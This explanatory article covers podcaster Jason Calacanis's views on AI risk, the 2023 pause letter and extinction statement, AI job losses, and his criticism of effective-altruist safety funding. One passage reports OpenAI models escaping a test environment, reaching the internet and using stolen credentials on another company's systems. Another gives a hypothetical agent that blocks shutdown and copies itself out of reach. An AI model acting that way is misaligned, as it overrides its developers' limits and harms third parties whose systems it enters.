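# Jason Calacanis on AI Safety, Existential Risk and the "Doomer" Debate

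## Who Calacanis is and what the argument over AI risk is about

Jason Calacanis (born 1970) is an American podcaster and angel investor, someone who buys shares in very young companies. He and three other venture capitalists, Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks and David Friedberg, host All-In, a talk show on business, technology and politics. He also hosts This Week in Startups and This Week in AI, and writes a newsletter. He now regularly discusses artificial intelligence and the technology industry's dispute over whether AI could one day cause a catastrophe, or even human extinction, and whether anyone should slow it down for that reason.

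The dispute matters more on All-In than on most podcasts. The show has over a million YouTube subscribers, and in July 2025 its hosts helped moderate Winning the AI Race, a Washington summit where President Trump gave the first major AI speech of his second term. Sacks was by then Trump's adviser on AI, and for the fourteen months he held that job, Calacanis was arguing with a serving official whenever the two disagreed about AI.

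### Career, programmes and interests

Calacanis began in the 1990s as a reporter covering New York's internet industry and published a trade magazine about it, the *Silicon Alley Reporter*. He then co-founded Weblogs, Inc., a blog network that AOL agreed to buy in 2005 for $25–30 million. His work with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital led to his best-known investment, $25,000 in Uber, which was worth roughly $100 million by 2017. According to his official biography, the All-In Podcast's *Jason Calacanis*, he has invested in more than 350 early-stage startups, including Robinhood, Thumbtack, Calm and Superhuman.

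*This Week in Startups* has run since 2009 and *All-In* since March 2020. Calacanis released the first episode of *This Week in AI* on 18 February 2026 and announced the show to his newsletter readers on 11 March. He bills it as an "experts-only" podcast where he discusses the news with guests at chief-executive level. The guests on the first five episodes all ran companies that build AI, test it or supply the machinery for it. Their products include chips, data centres, self-driving excavators, dictation software and a note-taking system for doctors.

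The newsletter, JCal from All In, appears irregularly on Substack, and many of the posts advertise episodes and events. Calacanis's more substantial posts on AI, such as "Why We Don't Talk About Job Destruction" (June 2025) and "The Terror of the Great AI Displacement" (November 2025), are about work.

Calacanis has invested in hundreds of startups, so he gains if AI lets small companies do more with fewer people, and may lose if new rules make AI products slower or more expensive to launch. His official biography has no list of AI holdings, so the size of this interest is unclear. Some of the show's sponsors also sell AI products, such as Quadratic's AI spreadsheet. These interests give him reasons to want the industry to grow, which makes his expressions of worry somewhat more telling than his reassurances. This is a loose inference, though, because alarming talk also draws listeners.

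Calacanis and Sacks have ties beyond their podcast. Sacks was a limited partner in an early Calacanis fund, so Calacanis invested money for him. Both men helped Elon Musk reorganise Twitter after Musk bought it in 2022. Musk had earlier backed Mahalo, a web directory that Calacanis ran until 2014, and was also one of the most prominent people to call for a pause in AI development. Calacanis therefore has friends and backers on both sides of the argument.

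### David Sacks

Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal, founded the workplace network Yammer and co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. Lai and Lowenkron (2024), in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, reported his appointment on 5 December 2024, and he took up the post the following January. He served as a special government employee, which limited him to 130 days of work, though The Daily Signal noted that these days were not consecutive. On 26 March 2026 Reuters reported that he was stepping down. He moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of outside experts that he co-chairs with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. There is no record of his having left that position by December 2026. He spoke as a private investor until January 2025, then for fourteen months as a government employee with a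 policy to defend.

### What kinds of danger people mean

People who argue about "AI risk" often mean different things by it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths, that humanity would survive. An engineered epidemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but it would be existential only if humanity never recovered.

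Loss of control, one route to either outcome, is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, access to its computers. If a thief gets into the system and orders the agent to steal patient records, that is misuse. If the hospital hands its billing to the agent and dismisses forty clerks, that is job displacement. In both cases the agent does what it was told. Loss of control would begin if the agent, told to keep the billing running, blocked the staff's attempts to switch it off and copied itself to machines they could not reach.

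A case from the summer of 2026 shows how part of this can happen. Fortune (2026) described a security breach that OpenAI had disclosed, in which its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased research system broke out of a closed test environment and found an unknown flaw that let them onto the open internet. They then used stolen credentials to get into another company's live systems. This fits the first half of the definition, since the models acted outside the limits their developer had set. The second half is much harder to meet, and OpenAI could still investigate and report what had happened.

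Two more terms are needed to explain why some researchers expect the second half to become possible. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that makes the next AI more capable, with less and less human help. The worry is that AI systems will take over the work of AI researchers, and that each generation will then help build a better one faster than people can check the results. At some point the systems would be so much more capable than the people overseeing them that those people could not tell what the systems were doing, or could not stop it.

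The first step is no longer remote. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a July 2026 letter that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. The employees wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much progress would then speed up.

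A sceptic can reject any of these steps. They may doubt that automated research will speed up progress very much, or they may expect superintelligence but think it will remain a tool, because a system can be extremely capable without having aims that conflict with its owner's. People who agree that AI will soon be very powerful can therefore still disagree about whether it will stay under human control, and much of the disagreement among technology investors is about that last step.

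### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Two public texts from the spring of 2023 set the terms of the debate, and people still confuse them. The earlier one is the pause letter from the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

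During the six-month pause, the institute wanted labs and independent experts to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on making existing systems more accurate and reliable would continue. The institute also wanted lasting changes, including new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm that AI causes and public money for safety research. It argued that society had paused dangerous technologies before, citing examples that included human cloning and gain-of-function research (experiments that can make microbes more dangerous).

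In the letter, the institute asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, whether people should automate away all the jobs, whether they should build nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Only the last two questions concern existential risk. Someone could sign out of worry about jobs alone, or share every worry and still refuse to sign because a pause seemed unworkable.

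The extinction statement followed on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It describes reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", comparable to preventing pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for a pause, set a deadline, specify which models are too powerful to train or ask governments to act. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, distinguished immediate risks such as malicious use and misinformation from the risk that future AIs might threaten human existence, and urged governments and industry to confront both.

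So the letter called for a halt, while the statement only ranked a risk. The Center for AI Safety later made the same distinction, saying that its statement was meant to establish a consensus about the danger and the institute's letter to call for a specific policy on a clear timetable. That difference allowed people who were building AI systems to sign the statement. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) contrasts Altman's signature with the earlier letter's call for a moratorium. Someone can therefore oppose a pause and still believe that AI could kill everyone, so a podcaster's hostility to the letter cannot establish what he thinks of the danger.

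The demands have since moved in two directions. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The lab employees of July 2026 wanted something milder. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" but are concerned about how the technology is advancing. He said the companies want the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support at that point.

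Neither Calacanis nor Sacks appears in the available lists of signatories to the two 2023 texts. The evidence is fairly good for the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as archived on 31 May 2023, lists several hundred names, and the organisation confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact. The only similar name is David Sachs, a geneticist at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. But the archived page ends at a button for showing more names, so the list is incomplete, and either man could have signed later.

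The evidence on the pause letter is thin. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported more than 1,100 signatories at launch, and the total eventually reached 31,810. Neither man is among the first 505 names in *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of the early list, which has the same geneticist at number 456. Those 505 names are under two per cent of the final total. They include most of the celebrities whom newspapers picked out, so a well-known investor who signed early would probably be there, but the list cannot rule out a later signature. Even a name on the early list would need checking, because the Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that some people had been "incorrectly and maliciously added" before the official launch.

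### How to weigh what a podcast host says

There is no signature to go on, so the evidence for Calacanis's views is mostly what he has said aloud, much of it as part of his job. A host who asks a guest whether AI could kill us all may be frightened, or may want a lively answer. Hosts also present the views of people who are absent, or state an opinion more strongly than anyone holds it to give the panel something to argue with. A question or a paraphrase is therefore weak evidence of what he believes. A direct first-person assertion is better evidence, especially if he repeats it on another day or defends it when a co-host objects. A signed article is better still, because he had time to choose the words.

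It can also be hard to tell who said what. All-In has four hosts who interrupt each other, and transcription software often attributes one host's words to another. Even short written notes can contain errors. In the notes to the This Week in AI episode of 11 March 2026, one guest is Spiros Xanthos in the title and Spiros Santos in the timestamps. An unlabelled remark in a transcript is stronger evidence if the surrounding conversation identifies the speaker, for example when someone answers him by name.

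Episode notes are also hard to interpret because they seldom attribute opinions to a particular person. The notes for 25 February 2026 describe a viral "doom post" as "completely wrong", but don't make clear whether this was the view of Calacanis, one of his two guests or a producer. The post forecast ten per cent unemployment and a stock-market crash, not extinction. "Doomer", a usually dismissive label for someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe, can be as ambiguous as "doom". A joke about doomers may be aimed at people who fear for jobs, people who fear for the species, or both.

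The date of a remark also matters, because someone speaking in the spring of 2023 was talking about the prospects of systems like GPT-4 and had not seen models break out of a test environment. Calacanis has published articles about AI and jobs under his name, so his considered opinion on that subject is available in writing, but most of the evidence for his views on extinction and loss of control comes from conversations.

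## What Calacanis says about the dangers of AI and about pausing it

Calacanis has said since at least April 2023 that AI could do enormous damage. He describes damage from criminals who use AI and from companies that replace their staff with it, and by 2025 he was writing mainly about the lost jobs. He is not known to have supported a pause. When Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world ought to be able to arrange one, he replied that the company did not need to ask.

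The strongest version of Calacanis's position, pieced together from remarks three years apart, is roughly that companies should hold back or police the AI tools they release, because these tools are already powerful enough to hurt people and they improve within days. If the companies do this well, the government can stay out of it. But the government has to step in on lost jobs and share out the gains from automation, because a company that automates its work would not want to undo it.

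### Hackers, agents and self-regulation in 2023

All-In Podcast's *E122* discussed the pause letter on 31 March 2023, nine days after the letter's date. The show notes link to the letter and to a Reddit post titled "I lost everything that made me love my job", so the hosts had material on both control of AI and employment. A published summary of the episode covers AI that improves itself, the fear of losing control and the letter's famous signatories. It does not include Calacanis's view of a pause, and his response to the letter is unknown.

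Two weeks later Calacanis was much more forthcoming. The main subject of All-In Podcast's *E124*, on 14 April, was AutoGPT, a free program about two weeks old that let a language model prompt itself. It split a user's assignment into a list of tasks and could add more as it finished each one. A friend of Sacks had asked it to plan a child-friendly wine tasting, and it found a venue with a lawn, drew up a schedule and worked out a budget. The transcript has no speaker labels, but the hosts use each other's names often enough to show who is talking in most of the important passages.

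Calacanis introduced the program by saying that a company could tell its agents to find sales leads, write to them and put demonstrations in a salesperson's calendar, "thus eliminating a bunch of jobs". Later he suggested that the whole team at Industrial Light & Magic or Pixar might be unnecessary within the decade.

The talk turned to danger when Calacanis read out a tweet by Palihapitiya, who wanted a new federal body like the Food and Drug Administration to vet AI models before release. Calacanis first asked, apparently in disbelief, whether he really wanted the government to come in. After Palihapitiya described a hacker with no technical skill ordering an agent to bring down a plane, Calacanis added his own examples. Someone could tell an agent to look up the electrical grid's weaknesses and keep attacking until it succeeded, or to build fake websites, harvest people's passwords and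 delete everything in their accounts. He estimated that identity theft already affected a low single-digit percentage of people, and said criminals with these tools could increase that tenfold. The most extreme outcome he raised was "a global financial collapse".

Sacks objected that Calacanis was describing capabilities that did not exist yet. Calacanis cited a tweet, posted five minutes earlier, from a developer whose agents were building and launching websites with working logins. He considered a phishing site, which tricks people into typing in their passwords, technically the same thing. The comparison was fair for the website, but it left out the rest of the operation, from choosing victims to moving the stolen money, and nobody had shown an agent doing all of that.

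His remedy was much milder than his examples. He said an industry can regulate itself, as Hollywood did with film ratings, or an outside body can regulate it, as with drugs and cars. He thought "now is the time for self regulation", to avoid "the massive heavy hand of government". The speaker is fairly clearly Calacanis, because he says he never expected to be steel-manning Palihapitiya's argument (putting it as strongly as possible) while Sacks and Friedberg were both arguing against it.

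Film ratings are an odd model for AI self-regulation because studios have no wish to harm their audiences, while the people in Calacanis's examples are thieves and saboteurs who would never join a ratings board. Self-regulation could still stop them if they had to get their models from a handful of companies, because those companies could watch for misuse and cut them off. But Friedberg pointed out in the same conversation that GPT-4 might take up only a few terabytes, so anyone with a copy could run it on their own servers, where its maker's self-regulation wouldn't stop them.

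All the examples that are clearly from Calacanis involve misuse. One host in the episode gave an example closer to loss of control, saying that an AI told to make sure no humans get cancer might decide that the logical way was to kill all the humans. The owner in this example means well, but the system uses a method the owner never intended. The speaker may have been Calacanis or Palihapitiya, and the context doesn't make clear which.

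He also doesn't mention a pause in any of the lines that are clearly his. He was struck by how fast AI was moving, with something "mind blowing" arriving every 48 hours. Many people signed the pause letter because of that speed, but he took it as a reason for AI companies to police themselves quickly.

On 19 May the hosts discussed Sam Altman's appearance before the Senate. The notes to All-In Podcast's *E129* (2023) list "preemptive regulation", a comparison between AI and nuclear technology, and regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms lawmakers wanted to restrain. The notes do not attribute opinions on these topics to particular hosts. The extinction statement came out eleven days later, and there is no known direct response to it from Calacanis either. This gap in the record does not show that he ignored either text.

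### Jobs as the first danger

Calacanis said in the AutoGPT episode that software first augments workers, then automates their work and perhaps finally makes them obsolete. In November 2023 he gave founders similar advice in a newsletter post called "Startup productivity in the age of AI: automate, deprecate, delegate". He introduced it by saying he had watched the founders he backed work out how to do more with less.

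By 2025 he was presenting the same process as a threat. Calacanis gave "Why We Don't Talk About Job Destruction" the subtitle "...but we must", and presented the subject of "The Terror of the Great AI Displacement" as something that workers and politicians all quietly fear. On 17 February 2026 he published "OpenClaw & The Great Hiring Hiatus", named partly after a free AI agent, with the subtitle "AGI is here. It's just not implemented yet." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

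The February subtitle is a bolder claim about AI than many safety researchers would make. People who fear losing control of AI usually expect the risk to become serious around AGI, but Calacanis paired AGI's arrival with a slowdown in hiring. "Not implemented yet" suggests that he expects the harm to come as employers adopt existing systems, without any further breakthrough. Between June 2025 and March 2026 he published three posts about AI and work, and none of his titles or subtitles mentioned extinction, loss of control or a pause. This is decent evidence that jobs were more on his mind than those risks, though titles are weak evidence of what he argues.

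He pressed the point on All-In on 29 May 2026, citing executives such as Mark Zuckerberg who had blamed AI for layoffs, according to Shortform (2026), a podcast summary service. Sacks and Palihapitiya replied that technology companies had hired too many people after the pandemic and were using AI as an excuse. The executives' explanations are weak evidence, since shareholders would rather hear that AI has made a company more efficient than that it hired badly. Sacks also pointed to an unemployment rate of 4.3% and a 15% rise over the year in job advertisements for software engineers. Those figures suggest that mass displacement has not yet begun, but they don't rule it out in the future.

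A week later, in This Week in Startups' *Anthropic wants to slow AI down and Bernie wants 50%* (2026), recorded on 5 June, Calacanis predicted that AI would be "the number one deciding issue" in the 2028 presidential election, ahead of inflation and wars. He called the election "the AI job displacement election". He thought candidates would attack AI companies for becoming worth trillions of dollars while jobs disappeared and a few people in Silicon Valley got rich.

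Calacanis was reacting to a video in which Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock, so that the public would own a share of them. He called this "completely insane" but expected it to be popular with both left and right. Voters believe that the companies took everyone's writing and art without permission to train their models, and he agreed, though he left it to the courts to decide whether that was legal. He predicted that Anthropic and OpenAI would eventually offer about 10% of their equity for public purposes such as job retraining.

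His own remedy was a "grand bargain", though the figures shifted as he talked. People earning under about $75,000 would pay a token $750 a year in tax, with no deductions, and those earning up to $100,000 would pay perhaps $2,000. The government would close food stamps, housing aid and other means-tested programmes, pool the money and send it directly to anyone earning less than about $40,000 or $50,000, on a sliding scale. Calacanis guessed, without giving a source, that less than half of each dollar now reaches the people who need it. Children would also have a stake in the stock market through Invest America, the scheme of investment accounts better known as Trump accounts.

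As his co-host Lon Harris said, this could appeal to both parties as a way of simplifying welfare. It is less convincing as an answer to mass unemployment. The pool contains only what the existing programmes cost, and many workers would pay less under the token tax than they do now. If AI put millions out of work, more people would draw on the pool and fewer would pay tax. Cutting administration would free some money, but the saving would not grow with the number of claimants. The bargain would need a new source of funds, and the obvious one is a share of the AI companies' profits or stock, which is a smaller version of the Sanders plan.

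Calacanis also relied on a study of guaranteed income that Altman had put $14 million into. It gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The people who got the larger sum worked somewhat fewer hours but did not stop working, and some used the money to retrain or to take a job with better prospects. Calacanis's interpretation, that a little security lets people plan further ahead, is reasonable. But the payments supplemented wages, so the study cannot show how people would live without wages. The article Harris read from similarly described the study as useful but "not what we're going to need for this next phase".

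### Anthropic's call for an option to pause

Earlier in the same episode, Calacanis gave his clearest known response to the idea of slowing AI down. Harris read aloud parts of a post that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published the day before. In it, the company's heads of internal research and policy warned that AI models were showing signs of being able to improve themselves, and said that a slower global pace would "likely be a good thing". They wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that society, and research on making AI do what people intend, would have time to keep up.

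In his first reaction, Calacanis said he was tired from travelling, had seen the news pass in his Twitter feed and had not understood exactly what was going on. He wanted to know why Anthropic was asking now, when it had just acted responsibly by withholding its Mythos model. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, had told him that his firm was among the first to use Mythos and had found and closed many weaknesses in its own systems. "So they did exactly the right thing," Calacanis said of Anthropic. "They don't need to call for a global thing." He also expected Sanders to use the post in his campaign against the AI companies.

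The episode's web page also says that Calacanis told Anthropic to shut down Claude if it is too dangerous, but the transcript of the full conversation attributes the whole line to Harris. The transcription software split the sentence between the two men in the opening montage, which may explain the mistake.

This part of the conversation lasted under three minutes. Calacanis then asked for the Sanders video, and the two men spent about twenty minutes on ownership, copyright, jobs and benefits. The video includes a warning that AI smarter than people could "function independent of human control", which Calacanis did not discuss. But he cited Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk as authorities on job losses, asking, "So who are you going to believe?" He trusted the AI companies' forecasts about employment more readily than Anthropic's request for a way to slow down.

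His reasoning about Mythos has some merit. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, which is close to the danger he had described in 2023, and a general release would have helped attackers and defenders at once. By letting companies like Palo Alto Networks use it first, Anthropic gave defenders a head start. It did this without a treaty or inspectors, whereas nobody has yet managed a global pause.

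But the head start lasts only until a rival releases an equally good model, and a company can't control when its rivals do that. If it loses customers by waiting while competitors catch up, it will have less reason to wait the next time, and less influence over the industry if it does.

Withholding a product also does little about the danger in Anthropic's post, because recursive self-improvement would happen inside the company and could continue whether or not the public had the newest model. One of the systems involved in OpenAI's security breach of summer 2026 had never been released. To slow recursive self-improvement, a company would have to limit its own research, and it would then fall behind any rival that carried on.

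The case for coordination is that every lab might prefer a world in which they all slow down, yet still refuse to go first. An agreement that outsiders can check makes it easier for a company to be careful, because it no longer has to assume that the others are racing ahead. Anthropic could stop its own work tomorrow, but it cannot by itself make a general slowdown possible. This also answers Harris's challenge, because if Anthropic shut down Claude, its customers would go to OpenAI and Google, and AI would probably advance almost as fast. But nothing he read out committed Anthropic to slowing down under any particular conditions, so his challenge still has some merit.

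Calacanis described the post as a call for a global pause, which goes further than the words Harris quoted. He could have argued that even the option of a pause is unrealistic. The best objection to Anthropic's proposal is the difficulty of getting rival states to agree, and Friedberg had said in 2023 that the world's more than 180 countries were not all going to regulate together. Even so, if coordination proves impossible, restraint by one company will not slow down the others.

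## His view of effective altruists and AI safety advocates

Calacanis's harshest known remarks about people who warn of an AI catastrophe come from an All-In conversation on 31 May 2025. He called effective altruists "delusional" and agreed with Palihapitiya that people with money at stake were using them. He had opened the same conversation by saying that people were right to be concerned about AI, which is compatible with thinking badly of those who campaign about it. Most of the factual case against the campaigners came from an article he put on screen, and from Sacks and Palihapitiya.

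### Effective altruism and its money

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It first became known for supporting cheap, well-tested charities, such as those that hand out mosquito nets in sub-Saharan Africa. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched its central organisation with two colleagues in February 2012, according to *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile history by communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, published in Techdirt.

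Part of the movement turned to AI by applying the same reasoning to unlikely disasters. With about eight billion people alive today, cutting the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million of them on average, before counting anyone not yet born. Some members concluded that preventing such disasters should come before short-term causes, a position they call longtermism, as Roytburg (2025) explains in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. The weak point is the size of the reduction, since a charity can count the nets it hands out but nobody can measure how far a grant for AI research changes the odds of extinction.

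Open Philanthropy provided much of the money for AI safety. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In the announcement, it said it had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" starting in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

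Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that it originally saw AI as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". By the time of the interview, it had given away $7 billion, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna. AI seems to account for a fairly small part. An undated estimate on Longterm Wiki puts its giving to AI safety since 2017 at $336 million, about 12% of its total over that period.

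### The conversation of 31 May 2025

Calacanis began the first segment of All-In Podcast's *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside* with "AI doomerism", which he described as people being concerned, "rightfully so", that AI could significantly affect the world. His example was a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that unemployment could rise to between 10 and 20 per cent. He therefore endorsed the concern directly, but mostly in relation to jobs. He then asked Sacks whether "a group of people maybe, with a different agenda" was taking the worry further.

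Ten minutes later he brought up effective altruism himself. He said its followers were backing a large number of organisations, and he guessed that people in the industry would call this astroturfing, or passing off a paid campaign as a popular movement. He then showed a diagram and, citing an article, said a group of people had put $1.6 billion into organisations, in his own words, "to scare the bejesus out of everybody" and make YouTube and TikTok videos.

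Sacks supplied most of the detail. He described the organisations as fronts for one ideology, with Open Philanthropy as the "feeder" for nearly all of them, and said they wanted governments to control computing power worldwide. He called their backers committed leftists and Trump haters. He also pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy's grants, was married to Amodei's sister, an Anthropic co-founder, and that two senior Biden officials on AI now worked at the company. The marriage is real, but Sacks spoke as if Karnofsky still handed out the money. Karnofsky had joined Anthropic in January 2025, which gave him a closer tie to the company but meant he no longer controlled the grants.

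Palihapitiya said Anthropic's safety warnings tended to coincide with "key fundraising moments". Calacanis asked whether he meant people were doing this for nefarious reasons, and Palihapitiya preferred to call it smart.

Calacanis interrupted Sacks to give the advocates' side. He said they would say they were worried about jobs in the short term and about a superintelligence that might kill humanity, "as science fiction as it is". He noted that Musk had also called the chance of this nonzero, but said the advocates had turned it into almost a certainty. That description fits a few advocates, but AI researchers commonly give lower odds of a catastrophe, though some go far higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) includes figures of 10% and 20%.

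About twenty minutes in, Calacanis said all three of his co-hosts could be right at once. He described the effective altruists as people "some might call useful idiots", or people with god complexes who thought they had a formula for where the rich should put their money. He allowed that they might be "the smartest kids in the room", but he thought them delusional. He said Palihapitiya was "absolutely correct" that people with economic interests were using the altruists to become one of the three winning AI companies. He in effect accused those people of regulatory capture, adding that they wanted to get their candidates into office and stop others from buying H100s, the Nvidia chips that companies use to train AI.

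This is good evidence of what he thought that day. He first qualified "useful idiots" with "some might call", but moments later he dropped the qualifier. As host, he was also tying together three colleagues' opinions, which encourages agreement, and he didn't name anyone who was using the effective altruists in this way.

His jibe about a formula applies better to funding mosquito nets than to funding AI safety. Coefficient Giving concedes that formal cost-effectiveness analysis is "less illuminating" for catastrophic risks, where the funder relies more on judgement. The complaint about god complexes therefore has some force, because a few donors are acting on odds that nobody can check. Berger's answer, in his interview with Smith, is that philanthropy should fund causes that have a strong ethical case but would not win a majority vote.

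### What the $1.6 billion counts

Weiss-Blatt wrote the article Calacanis showed, and the All-In Podcast's official notes link to it on her newsletter, AI Panic. Her funding totals have changed over time. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year of AI Panic*, she wrote that effective altruism had put half a billion dollars into the "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem since 2014. In a later post, which survives in a bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*, she explained that public data had produced two totals, $500 million and $883 million. Neither included $665 million for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. With that money added, she put the totals at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

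The $1.6 billion is probably an update of the larger sum, though it is unclear where the last $100 million comes from. If so, it counts roughly a decade of funding for organisations concerned with existential risk, however they spent it. Her map of them includes university labs and blogs, as Roytburg notes, and Open Philanthropy's share has paid for technical safety research. Calacanis presented the whole field's funding as a budget for frightening the public. More than two-fifths of the $1.5 billion went to one institute, and the total does not show how much of that money the institute has spent.

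Some of the money does pay for publicity. In spring 2026 TWiST Ticker, the staff newsletter of Calacanis's startup show, ran *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*, which summarised a Washington Post investigation of groups that work with influencers to spread warnings about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute was one of these groups. So the videos Calacanis mentioned exist, but how much of the $1.6 billion went to them is unknown.

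### FTX, OpenAI and the word "doomer"

Effective altruism had been in trouble since November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later convicted of fraud. He had become the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects, according to 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation. The organisation had presented him as a good example on its podcast, and withdrew the endorsement on 17 November.

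All-In covered FTX's collapse on 12 November, and its notes list "red flags" about Bankman-Fried and a lack of governance (All-In Podcast, 2022). A machine-generated summary by Summify includes the claim that effective altruism in finance can be "a guise for fraud", but it doesn't identify who said this, if anyone did, so Calacanis's view of the movement at the time is unknown. In May 2025 it was Sacks who brought up Bankman-Fried.

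Calacanis is also not known to have said whether he blamed effective altruism for the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in November 2023. Many people in the industry did, and more than one board member had ties to the movement.

Calacanis uses "doomer" loosely. In May 2025 he applied "doomerism" to any serious concern about AI's effects, including Amodei's about unemployment. That definition would also cover Calacanis himself after he published "Why We Don't Talk About Job Destruction" the following month. The staff newsletter was more careful, borrowing Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" for its headline but explaining that the campaign was about superintelligence, not jobs.

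Calacanis had a low opinion of the advocates but still wanted to argue with their defenders. When the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic against Sacks in October 2025, Calacanis invited Hoffman back on the show, according to Crypto News Navigator, a minor news site.

### Whether motives are a reason to discount the warnings

The hosts never set out their argument formally, but it is roughly that listeners should discount the advocates' warnings because the advocates share funders, the funders share an ideology, and some of them gain when people are afraid.

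The claim about shared funding is largely true. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy gave $2.9 million to start the Horizon Institute, which places fellows in government offices. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that Open Philanthropy also gave early money to Humans First, a campaign that grew out of a Center for AI Safety project. Someone who hears the same warning from ten groups with one funder has not heard ten independent judgements. But these groups have different aims, as some EA-aligned organisations call for a pause, while Open Philanthropy has funded research at companies that a pause would stop.

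Many of the funders do share effective altruist ideas. But Sacks's claim that the ideology is a left-wing plan for bigger government is harder to accept when one of the beneficiaries is courting Trump's supporters. The shared ideas also don't show whether the funders' concern about AI came before or after they joined the movement. People who find the arguments about AI convincing tend to join the movement that takes them seriously, and then give money to it.

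The strongest evidence of financial gain is that Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's largest donors, were early investors in Anthropic (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They have funded warnings about AI and also stood to profit from a company that markets itself as more careful than its rivals. The evidence that warnings are timed to fundraising is weaker. Palihapitiya cited only a language model's assessment that his claim was "relatively accurate". The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* gives a more specific example from 2026, when Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after Amodei published an essay on AI's dangers. But a company that often raises money and often issues warnings will produce such coincidences by chance. To show a pattern, someone would have to list all the warnings and funding rounds and find that they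 fall closer together than chance would predict.

Even Sacks thought the warnings were sincere. When Palihapitiya suggested that Anthropic's people believed in the danger only while raising money, Sacks replied, "I think they believe it all the time".

Weiss-Blatt's own research supports the same conclusion. She collected years of forum posts in which leading effective altruists advised each other to talk about poverty in public and keep quiet about AI, because AI put people off. One organiser admitted in 2018 that it was "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". The posts are a fair reason to question the movement's candour with newcomers. But effective altruists probably did not invent their fear of AI to raise funds, since they were hiding it to make fundraising easier.

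Even if all of this were true, the conclusion would not follow. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Motives matter more when listeners have to take someone's word, as with Amodei's unemployment forecast, than when the work can be checked. After the summer 2026 breach, OpenAI itself brought in Redwood Research, which had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, to help analyse what its models had done.

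Responding to Sacks, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum".

EA money does not easily explain why some people fear an AI catastrophe. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among those who have warned of one. Both were leading AI researchers before Open Philanthropy entered the field, so any grants they or their institutes later received did not make them experts. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, set off the public argument over extinction in September 2026 with a post about his resignation from Anthropic, and he is unlikely to have resigned to help the company raise money. Musk, whom Calacanis cited, is a friend of two of the hosts.

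The hosts have financial interests too. Gizmodo (2025) reports that The New York Times counted more than 430 crypto and AI companies among Sacks's investments while he was setting government policy. A listener who discounts Anthropic's warnings because the company stands to profit should discount the hosts' reassurances for the same reason. In the newsletter with the "Doomer Industrial Complex" headline, Calacanis also invited investors to a private pitch session for the 36th group of startups in his accelerator.

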